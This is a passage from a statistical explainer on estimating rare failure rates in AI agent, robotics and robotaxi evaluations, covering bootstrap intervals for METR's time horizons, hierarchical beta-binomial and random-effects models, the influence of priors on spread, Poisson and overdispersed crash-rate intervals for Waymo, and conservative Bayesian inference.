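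If the analyst resamples whole runs but has only one run of 10,000 jobs, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. If the effects of an accident fade after a few jobs, the analyst can instead use a block bootstrap, which resamples long stretches of consecutive jobs. That would not work if the effects last for the whole run, as when a part bent in the first hour stays in the machine all week. If runs share a layout and the forecast is about new layouts, the unit to resample is the layout.

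The benchmark counts jobs still open when a run ends separately as unfinished, because looking only at completed jobs can favour a robot that does the easy ones first. Holiday Robotics had not yet compared any control policies on the seven tasks, so it is unknown how many runs such a comparison would need.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, publishes perhaps the best-known bootstrap intervals in AI evaluation, for its estimates of an agent's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time.

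METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, and tasks that are more open-ended. The intervals discussed here come from the earlier set, version 1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks.

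METR (2026) explains the calculation in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Each agent attempts each task several times, typically eight. METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, giving less weight to tasks from large families. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For each bootstrap sample, METR draws families, tasks within those families, and attempts within those tasks, then recalculates the weights and refits the curve.

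No simple variance formula covers all those steps, so the bootstrap is a natural choice. But redrawing all three levels raises the double-counting problem again. For a plain average over large, balanced groups, this resampling would count the variance between families once, the variance between tasks in a family about twice, and the variance between attempts about three times. METR's families have only about three tasks each on average, and the horizon is not an average, so it is unclear how much the bootstrap overstates the variance, if at all.

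Repeated attempts at the same task probably contribute little to the uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all attempts had the same result in 83% of agent-task pairs. A model that treats attempts as independent given task length predicts about 60%. Resampling only attempts would therefore give intervals that are far too narrow. When Nguyen and Fithian compare statistical models on these data, they use the 79 task families as their units.

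Even with 228 tasks, the intervals are very wide:

| Agent | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first row comes from a January note on the method's limitations, where METR (2026) stresses that the horizon is not precise. The second comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Only 19 tasks were estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. If a redraw leaves out most of the long tasks that the agent failed, little is left to pull the curve down, and it crosses 50% at a much longer task length. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. METR's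 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Critics have focused on the shortage of long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes the wide, lopsided intervals to this shortage, and *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks. METR largely agrees that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty. When it removed the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7.

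Other criticisms concern errors that every redraw repeats. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's curve fitting raised the horizons of some recent models, and correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because it used the same faulty fitting method each time. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of those that take two to four hours.

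METR tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% but generally left them inside the published intervals. Nguyen and Fithian found larger problems for some older agents. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, a pattern that a straight line in log time cannot fit. When they let the line bend, some horizons between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

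The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact, although some come from a few people and others are estimates by experts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error could matter much more. If the recorded times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, but the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

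Comparisons between agents are also affected by shared errors, because the agents attempted the same tasks and so have part of their error in common. METR redraws the tasks separately for each agent, which suits an interval for one agent. To compare two agents, the analyst should apply each redrawn set of families and tasks to both and record the difference or ratio between their horizons.

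## Hierarchical models of failure across scenes

A hierarchical model treats every scene's failure rate as a draw from one distribution, whereas a bootstrap can only resample the tested scenes. The analyst chooses the distribution's shape and estimates its mean and spread from the data. The fitted distribution gives an interval for the population failure rate, a less noisy estimate for each tested scene, and a forecast for untested scenes. But a handful of failures contains little information about the spread, so the result can depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about it.

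### The beta-binomial model with priors

The beta-binomial model from the section on shared scenes becomes fully Bayesian once its mean and spread have priors. Write $p$ for the population failure rate and $\kappa$ for the sum $a+b$ of the beta distribution's parameters. Scene $i$ has $m_i$ rollouts and $y_i$ failures:

$$p\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1), \qquad \kappa\sim\text{a prior on the spread}$$

$$p_i\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(\kappa p,\ \kappa(1-p)\bigr), \qquad y_i\sim\text{Binomial}(m_i,\,p_i)$$

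As before, $\rho = 1/(\kappa+1)$, so scenes differ more when $\kappa$ is small.

Bowyer and colleagues give a short program that fits this model by importance sampling:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of $p$ and $\kappa$ from the priors.
2. Weight each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed counts in all the scenes.
3. Redraw the pairs with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
4. Take the middle 95% of the redrawn values of $p$ as the credible interval.

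The method is fast, but it wastes most of its draws when failures are very rare. If the plausible failure rates run from 0.05% to 0.15%, only about ten of 10,000 uniform draws will fall in that range. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this problem by moving step by step through the plausible values.

The analyst can use the redrawn pairs to estimate failure rates for the population, a tested scene, and a new scene. The values of $p$ describe the population rate. For a tested scene, the analyst draws a rate from Beta($\kappa p+y_i$, $\kappa(1-p)+m_i-y_i$) for each pair, which combines that scene's results with information from the other scenes. For a new scene, the analyst draws from Beta($\kappa p$, $\kappa(1-p)$). More rollouts in a tested scene sharpen the estimate for that scene but do little to improve the forecast for a new scene.

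### Logistic regression with random effects

The second model works with log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + u_i, \qquad u_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the log-odds of failure in an average scene, and the random effect $u_i$ is the difference between scene $i$'s log-odds and $\alpha$. A Bayesian analysis also needs priors on $\alpha$ and $\sigma$.

This model is easier to extend. An analyst can add a second random effect for the site, to account for similarity among scenes in one building, or a crossed one for the opponent. Known conditions such as rain or darkness can enter as ordinary predictors. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, used random effects for both participants and tasks. This model was chosen over one that treated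 the five tasks separately because it better predicted results left out of the fit. With only a few failures, such a check can seldom show which of two models predicts better.

The likelihood has no simple formula, because it averages the binomial probability of each scene's count over all possible values of $u_i$. Software computes that average numerically or uses MCMC. The model can include a scene with no failures, even though its observed log-odds are minus infinity.

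### An average scene and the average failure rate

Converting $\alpha$ back to a probability gives the failure rate of the median scene, which can be far below the population rate. For example, if $\alpha=-5.9$ and $\sigma=2.2$, the median scene fails 0.27% of the time, but the average over all scenes is 2.0% because a few bad scenes raise it. These values also give an intraclass correlation of 0.19, so the mean and correlation match those of the beta distribution fitted to the 400-episode example. The median of that beta distribution is only about 0.005%. The population rate is therefore much safer to report than the rate in a "typical" scene, which depends on the shape of the distribution the analyst chose.

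Dexter, Sondekoppam and Bayman (2025), in *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity*, show how much the median and average rates can differ in real data. They reanalysed 74 studies of nerve complications after ultrasound-guided anaesthesia, using random-effects logistic regression. The rate was 0.61% in the median study (95% interval 0.34% to 1.07%) and 2.17% on average (1.06% to 3.27%). Software that prints only the median rate would understate the average risk by a factor of more than three.

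### Partial pooling in the 400-episode example

There are two extreme ways to estimate one scene's failure rate. No pooling uses only that scene's rollouts, and complete pooling gives every scene the overall rate. A hierarchical model falls between them. With $p$ and $\kappa$ held fixed, the beta-binomial estimate for a scene is

$$\frac{y_i+\kappa p}{m_i+\kappa} = \frac{m_i}{m_i+\kappa}\cdot\frac{y_i}{m_i}+\frac{\kappa}{m_i+\kappa}\cdot p$$

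In the 400-episode example, $p$ is 2% and $\rho$ is 0.19, so $\kappa$ is about 4.3. Each scene's own rate gets 82% of the weight, and the overall rate of 2% gets the rest. The estimate for the scene with six failures falls from 30% to about 25%. The estimates for the two scenes with one failure each fall from 5% to 4.5%, and those for the 17 scenes with no failures rise from zero to about 0.35%.

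Pooling matters more when each scene has few rollouts. If a scene failed once in two rollouts, its raw rate is 50% and its pooled estimate is 17%. With so few rollouts, ranking scenes by raw rate would put many ordinary ones at the top by chance, and pooling reduces that noise.

Pooling can also hide a dangerous scene. A scene that always fails gets an estimate of only 33% if it has been run twice. For a scene with no failures in 20 rollouts, the 95% upper bound is 14% from its own data and about 2% under the hierarchical model. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the other scenes' data, which is reasonable if the scenes are interchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand marks one out as riskier. If the scene is the only one at night, the lower bound is falsely reassuring because it relies mostly on daytime scenes. The analyst can add a predictor for darkness, but with only one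 night scene, the estimated effect of darkness would depend mostly on the prior. A report should therefore give the raw counts for the worst scenes next to the pooled estimates, and engineers should rerun any scene that failed both of its only two rollouts, whatever its pooled estimate.

### Complete pooling in robotics

Some robotics papers use a beta posterior without the hierarchy. *Memory Without Curation* computes one posterior from the total successes and failures across all the tasks in a benchmark. One of its policies succeeded in 72.8% of 900 rollouts, 100 on each of nine tasks. The pooled posterior gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 76%.

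Success rates on the nine tasks ranged from 6% to 100%, but a pooled posterior treats all rollouts as interchangeable trials. Its standard error of 1.5 percentage points is too large for the average over these nine tasks. The correct figure is 0.9 points, because the test always includes exactly 100 rollouts of each task. For the average over a population of similar tasks, the standard error is 12.6 points, more than eight times the pooled figure.

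### Tests of the two models

Bowyer and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on simulated benchmarks with clustered questions. For each dataset, they drew an overall success rate from a uniform distribution and $\kappa$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1. They then drew a success rate for each cluster and answers to its questions. Only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size. In small samples, coverage was too low for clustered standard errors and for methods that ignored the clusters.

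The simulated data came from the same model and priors that the Bayesian analysis used, which makes the result less decisive. Coverage averaged over such data has to be right, apart from numerical error. In further tests, Bowyer and colleagues drew the overall success rate from narrower distributions, and coverage stayed close to ideal. They did not change the distribution of $\kappa$ or the beta shape. The narrower distributions had average success rates of 17%, 50% and 83%, so the tests do not show how the method handles rare failures.

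The evidence for random-effects logistic regression comes mostly from medicine. The usual alternative is a two-step method that converts each cluster's observed rate to log-odds and then takes a weighted average. Clusters with no events have infinite log-odds, so they need an arbitrary adjustment. Dexter and colleagues describe a 2008 simulation by Hamza and colleagues with 50 clusters of about 40 patients, a median rate of 7% and large differences between clusters. Intervals from the two-step method covered the true rate 10% of the time, compared with 94% for random-effects logistic regression.

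Dexter and colleagues ran their own simulation with 60 clusters and a true rate of 5%. Coverage was 94.7% when the fitted model had the right shape and about 92% when they fitted a probit model, which replaces log-odds with a similar scale. The probit model's shape is mildly wrong, whereas a population in which most scenes never fail would be a much larger departure.

They also argue against generalized estimating equations, which estimate the average rate without assuming a distribution for the clusters. On the anaesthesia data, this method gave 1.67% with an interval of 1.54% to 1.80%, and in their simulation its intervals contained the true rate 24% of the time. But when they left out one study at a time, the estimate stayed at 1.67% and the interval widened to −1.62% to 4.96%. The narrow interval therefore seems not to account for the clustering, so it is not good evidence against the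 clustered standard errors described earlier.

### Hierarchical models for AI benchmarks

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares the bootstrap with a beta-binomial hierarchical model. The bootstrap is simpler to run, but the hierarchical model can stabilise the results of tasks with few questions. It can also include prior knowledge, although that knowledge can be hard to express as a distribution.

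Their worked example shows how much the prior can contribute. Two models attempt three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A is right half the time on every task. Model B matches it on the two large tasks but gets 115 of the 200 questions right on the small one. The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero. The hierarchical interval correctly puts B ahead, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

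However, the priors carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and were centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so they favoured B even without any data. On the small task, they outweighed the 200 real answers by 20 to one. They also made B look better on the two large tasks, where the models had tied. The example shows the effect of a strong, correct prior, but not that hierarchical models extract more information from the data.

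The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is the most complete toolkit of this kind for AI tests. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use it to fit hierarchical binomial and beta-binomial models by MCMC, running four chains with at least 2,000 draws each and checking that the chains agree. The software applies these models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework.

One example from Luettgau and colleagues has 11,650 attempts by four language models at 165 GAIA tasks. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly, so the researchers use a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate.

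The method treats two models as equivalent if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky for rare failures. A model with very few rollouts has a wide interval that could contain almost any other model's, so this rule would treat a lack of data as evidence that the two are equally good.

Hierarchical models also require specifying which results belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts automatically by the similarity of their embeddings, the numerical representations that language models use for text. This reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4–73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. However, grouping can't correct for a test that misrepresents actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out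 that neither HiBayES nor Miller's method explicitly models how people will use the system.

### Estimates of zero spread

Analysts who avoid priors often estimate the spread by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed counts most probable. With few failures, that value is often zero. If every scene has the same number of rollouts, it is zero whenever the agent fails at least once but never more than once in the same scene. The hierarchical model then reduces to the naive one and gives the same interval.

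The estimated spread between scenes can easily be zero even when scenes differ. If scene rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 2% and a correlation of 0.19, about 13% of tests with 20 scenes and 20 rollouts per scene would have at least one failure but never two in the same scene. Another 4% would have no failures. An estimate of zero means only that the test did not detect a difference between scenes. Statisticians have proposed priors that rule out a spread of exactly zero, but the analyst must still decide how much spread is plausible.

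### How the prior on the spread changes the upper limit

The counts in the 400-episode example are strong evidence that failure rates differ between scenes. When we average over possible failure rates, the observed counts are nearly 20,000 times more probable at the best-fitting correlation, about 0.3, than at zero. But the size of the correlation remains uncertain, because every value from 0.1 to 0.67 makes the counts at least half as probable as the best-fitting value does.

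The table below compares four priors on $\kappa$ for these data, each paired with a uniform prior on the population rate. Bowyer and colleagues used the exponential prior with mean 1, and Luettgau and colleagues used the exponential prior with mean 10 in their model of GAIA. Longjohn and colleagues gave $a$ and $b$ separate exponential priors with mean 10,000 for a benchmark of image tasks.

| Prior on the spread | Prior median of ρ | Posterior mean failure rate | 95% credible interval |
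|---|---|---|---|
| κ exponential, mean 1 | 0.59 | 5.6% | 1.2% to 15% |
| ρ uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 4.9% | 0.9% to 14% |
| κ exponential, mean 10 | 0.13 | 3.2% | 0.7% to 9% |
| a and b exponential, mean 10,000 | 0.00006 | 2.2% | 1.0% to 3.9% |

The upper limit varies almost fourfold. Nearly all the values of $a$ and $b$ that the last prior allows imply that scenes hardly differ, although their wide range makes the prior look vague. More than 95% of the posterior probability stays on correlations below 0.001, despite strong evidence against zero correlation. The interval is nearly the same as the naive one, and the estimate for the scene with six failures drops from 30% to less than 3%.

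Priors on $\sigma$ need the same care. For differences between subject areas, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. At a failure rate of 2%, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 means that most scenes fail between 1.8% and 2.2% of the time. Their comparisons had thousands of answers, which could be enough to override this prior. Eight failures would be too few to do so in the example, where $\sigma$ has to be about 2.2.

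The first three posterior means are well above the observed 2%. When the correlation is high, more failures in a scene that has already failed add little information about the population, so the estimate depends mainly on the number of scenes with any failures, which is three. The uniform prior on the population rate then acts like a fourth failing scene. Fixing $\rho$ at 0.19 would give an interval of 0.7% to about 6%, but would ignore the uncertainty in $\rho$.

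With no failures, the two priors interact. If the prior on the failure rate is uniform, the improved agent's 400 clean rollouts are 19 times more probable under a correlation of 1 than under zero, even though they contain no sign of clustering. This happens because the uniform prior puts most of its probability on rates that would usually produce many failures, and at those rates a complete absence of failures is more probable when the correlation is high.

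### Reporting the sensitivity

A report is more useful if it gives the range of $\rho$ implied by the prior on the spread, because few readers can judge a prior on $\kappa$ or $\sigma$. The analyst can also simulate tests from the priors before looking at the results, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend, and check whether the simulated pattern of failures looks plausible.

A correlation borrowed from earlier agents may not hold for rare failures, so it makes sense to show the interval under at least two defensible priors, one favouring small differences between scenes and one favouring large ones. The exponential priors with means of 10 and 1 would suit the running example. The prior with means of 10,000 would be unsuitable because it favours a correlation near zero, which earlier tests of agents give no reason to expect.

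If the release limit were a 10% failure rate, the agent would pass under the first of those two priors and fail under the second. The 400 rollouts cannot determine which prior is right, so the testers would need to run the agent in more scenes.

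## Failures per mile in autonomous driving

A robotaxi can drive all day with no natural boundary between rollouts, so its failures are usually counted per mile. Even over hundreds of millions of miles, there can be too few serious crashes to estimate their rate precisely. Miles driven in the same city or with the same software are also correlated, as are rollouts in the same scene.

### The Poisson model

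Divide the distance driven into very short stretches, each with the same tiny chance of a crash, independent of the others. The number of crashes is then binomial, and as the stretches get shorter it approaches a Poisson distribution. With a crash rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of $k$ crashes in $E$ miles is

$$P(N=k) = e^{-\lambda E}\,\frac{(\lambda E)^k}{k!}$$

The mean and variance of the count are both $\lambda E$. The exact 95% interval is computed like the Clopper-Pearson interval, but with Poisson probabilities instead of binomial ones. Ten crashes in 100 million miles give an interval of 4.8 to 18.4 crashes per 100 million miles.

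The chance of no crashes is $e^{-\lambda E}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the failure-free distance needed to show, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that the rate is below $\lambda$:

$$E = \frac{-\ln\alpha}{\lambda}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, so this is the rule of three with miles in place of rollouts. ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise in automated driving without any malfunction, gives this formula in an example. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a car fails the test if a failure occurs before the end of the distance. Engineers can't keep driving after a failure to make up for it, because that would give an unsafe system a second chance to pass. They could allow for one failure from the start, but the required distance would be 58% longer.

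### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this calculation in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

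Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including about 100 million in the previous six months. Waymo says this is still too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the test of driving 275 million miles without a death.

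### Crash rates for driverless cars

Injuries are common enough to compare much sooner. Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Crash rates were significantly below the human benchmark for any injury, airbag deployment and serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower (95% interval 87% to 99%).

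Waymo's latest figures cover almost five times that distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions, and the intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo's do.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Rate per 100 million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 67 (58 to 78) | 377 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 29 (23 to 37) | 161 |
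| Serious injury or death | 3 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.2) | 21 |

The upper limit of the interval is 1.3 times the lower limit for crashes causing any injury, and 14 times the lower limit for those causing serious injury or death. The gap between autonomous and human drivers is so large that the comparison is still clear. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, the reduction in serious crashes is between 85% and 99%.

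The count of three serious crashes is also provisional. An earlier version of Waymo's page, with data to December 2025, also implies three, so the next 100 million miles added none. However, Waymo now marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time, and some of those cases could turn out to be serious.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, published a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same areas. Waymo had 64 crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, a rate 68% below the human one (95% interval 60% to 75%). There were 14 injury crashes, a rate 81% below the human one (68% to 89%).

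With smaller counts, the intervals become too wide to be useful. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate came from three crashes and had an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study. At the human rate it would have had about 1.1, so a fleet with that rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Nobody can make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), US companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage but cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

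### Errors in the human benchmark

Human drivers have so many crashes that chance hardly affects their measured rate. The IIHS benchmark is based on about 900,000 crashes. The larger uncertainty is about which crashes to count and which roads to compare, and more driving does not reduce it.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and denser areas tend to have higher crash rates. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix (1.95 and 1.33), but only about a tenth of it in San Francisco.

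The two analyses also count Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo includes any crash with an alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues leave out those that a person would probably not have reported. The overall reductions in injury crashes are still almost identical, at 82% and 81%. This agreement is reassuring, though both analyses rely on the same federal crash reports and on Waymo's own mileage.

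Different analysis choices could change either result by more than its error bar. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction would be 74%, outside the statistical interval of 79% to 85%. The researchers classed 39 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study as only "maybe" reportable, and leaving those out would raise the reduction from 68% to 88%.

### Why miles are not independent

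The Poisson model assumes that crashes happen one at a time, independently and at a constant rate. In practice, robotaxis pass the same awkward junctions every day, and a storm or a busy Saturday night raises the risk for every car in a city at once.

Counting injured people instead of crashes adds another kind of dependence. If half of all injury crashes injure one person and half injure three, the variance of the number of people injured is 2.5 times its mean, even if the crashes follow the Poisson model. A Poisson interval for the number of people injured would therefore be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6.

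Software is the shared cause of failure that most distinguishes robotaxis from human drivers. If a software version misjudges cyclists at dusk, every car running it does too, whereas other drivers may not share one person's misjudgment. A million miles driven by a thousand such cars can show how that version performs in many places, but they sample only one software release.

### Overdispersion

Counts that vary more than the Poisson model allows are overdispersed. The overdispersion factor is the variance of the count divided by its mean, so it plays the same role as the design effect. To estimate it, split the data into $G$ clusters, such as cities or weeks, and compare the observed count $N_g$ in each cluster with the number $\mu_g$ expected from its mileage:

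$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{(N_g-\mu_g)^2}{\mu_g}$$

The standard error then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\hat\phi}$. For small counts, a simple approximation is to divide the crashes and the miles by $\hat\phi$. If $\hat\phi = 2$, ten crashes in 100 million miles count as five in 50 million, and the interval widens from 4.8–18.4 to 3.2–23.3 per 100 million.

The negative binomial model describes where the extra variance comes from. As *Bayesian Node Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá* (2026) explains, it multiplies each cluster's Poisson rate by a random factor from a gamma distribution with mean 1. If that factor has variance $1/a$, the count has variance

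$$\mathrm{Var}(N_g) = \mu_g + \frac{\mu_g^2}{a}$$

The ratio of variance to mean is $1+\mu_g/a$, so it grows with the number of crashes expected in each cluster. If the standard deviation of city rates is 20% of their mean and each city expects 50 crashes, the variance is three times the Poisson value. Road engineers commonly use this model. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as a warning sign for crashes, switched to it after finding overdispersion between road segments.

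Another option is to resample whole places, vehicles or weeks. Resampling vehicles would account for a badly fitted sensor on one car but not for a software flaw that all the cars share. Resampling weeks would account for storms but not for a dangerous junction. Waymo publishes its mileage in small map cells, so outside researchers could resample places. With only three serious crashes, though, this would have the same problems as any other bootstrap with very few failures.

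### A widened interval for Waymo

Neither Waymo nor IIHS has published an overdispersion factor for driverless crashes, and there seems to be no established measurement. We can make a rough estimate from Waymo's city figures:

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Expected at Waymo's overall rate | Expected if the reduction were the same everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 62 | 32 |
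| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 56 | 99 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 45 | 30 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

For the crash rate itself, the factor is about 1.55. The standard error of the logarithm of the rate is $\sqrt{1.55/183}$, or 0.092. With five cities, the t multiplier is 2.78, so the limits are the estimate divided and multiplied by $e^{0.256}$, or 1.29. The interval widens from 58–78 to 52–87 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Five cities are too few to measure the factor well, and differences this large between cities would arise 18% of the time if every city had the same rate.

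The percentage reduction varies far more. If Waymo had cut the human injury rate by the same proportion in every city, it would have had about 99 injury crashes in San Francisco and 30 in Los Angeles, but it had 55 and 58. Here the factor is about 15, and the 95% interval for the reduction widens from 79–85% to roughly 61–92%. The wider interval is more appropriate for predicting the reduction in a new city, although Waymo didn't choose these five cities at random. Some of the variation may come from errors in the benchmarks, since the share of unreported crashes can differ between cities.

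Errors in mileage can also look like overdispersion. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, modelled 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The city totals give an overdispersion factor of about 38. But Jang split the miles between cities by their shares of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025, when Phoenix had 40%. Phoenix had only 26% of the four cities' miles in the first half of 2026, and using the 2026 shares cuts the factor to about 7. Neither split fits the study period exactly, so the true factor is uncertain. *Bayesian Selection of Edge Spectral Modes for Crash Counts* (2026) makes a related point about road networks, where differences in exposure can increase the variation in crash counts.

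### When old miles count for new software

Waymo pools its miles across software versions. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and that recent driving already has the most weight because the fleet has grown. The pooled rate fairly summarizes past driving, but it is weaker evidence of how the latest version will perform.

Comparing the crash rates of two versions directly requires many crashes. Waymo had 122 injury crashes in its first 170.7 million miles and 61 in the next 100.6 million, through June 2026, so its rate fell from 0.71 to 0.61 per million miles. Even under the Poisson model, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 38% fall to a 15% rise.

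Jang's model gives each software version its own effect on crash risk. It estimates that the most widely used version crashes about 14 times as often as the version before it, which is hard to believe. Waymo publishes miles by location but not by version, so the older version more likely drove far fewer miles than the model assumed. The model's forecasts for three new cities also look too low. Their medians are 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, while all four cities in the data had at least 2.9.

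The strictest rule is to restart the mile count after every software release. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would then need about 16 months without a software change to drive 275 million miles. Counting every old mile in full is too generous, because an update can introduce a new fault. A sensible compromise is to count old miles only to the extent that engineers can show the update did not make the car less safe. A new passenger screen should require much less evidence than a new path-planning system.

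### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for systems whose required failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing alone. The method needs only a few defensible beliefs, rather than the complete prior required by an ordinary Bayesian analysis, and uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Salako and Zhao applied it to correlated tests.

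Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$, before any driving, that a car's death rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The goal is to show that it is below the human rate $h$, which is higher. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $h$, where a dangerous car is hardest to detect. After $E$ miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below $h$ is at least

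$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon E}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon E}+(1-\theta)e^{-hE}}$$

If $h$ is Kalra and Paddock's human rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of it, an assessor who starts 90% confident would reach 95% after 76 million miles. One who starts 50% confident would need 300 million, more than in the original calculation.

The obvious objection is that the conclusions depend mostly on the prior. It is already a strong claim to be 90% sure, before any driving, that a car is ten times safer than a human driver. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) accept that Bayesian results depend on representing prior knowledge properly, and that finding suitable priors for self-driving cars is still an open problem. The method's advantage is that it makes the claim explicit, so a regulator can ask for the evidence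 behind it.

An earlier version's record could be part of that evidence, but only as far as engineers can trust the update. If they are 90% sure that the update did no harm and know nothing about how much harm it could have done otherwise, the earlier version's miles alone can never guarantee more than 90% confidence in the new version.

### Scenario-based testing

Because road driving is slow and risky, developers also test cars in chosen situations, mostly in simulation. They might start with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, then vary the speeds, distances and lighting. Waymo reports that in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But developers can learn little from crashes caused by human drivers about mistakes that only the software would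 make.

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical basis for deciding when to stop. Developers often stop when they have covered a planned set of situations, but coverage does not reveal how much risk remains. The authors would instead base the decision on the remaining failure rate. If category $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the situations in real driving and the car fails in a proportion $p_i$ of them, the overall failure rate per scenario is

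$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

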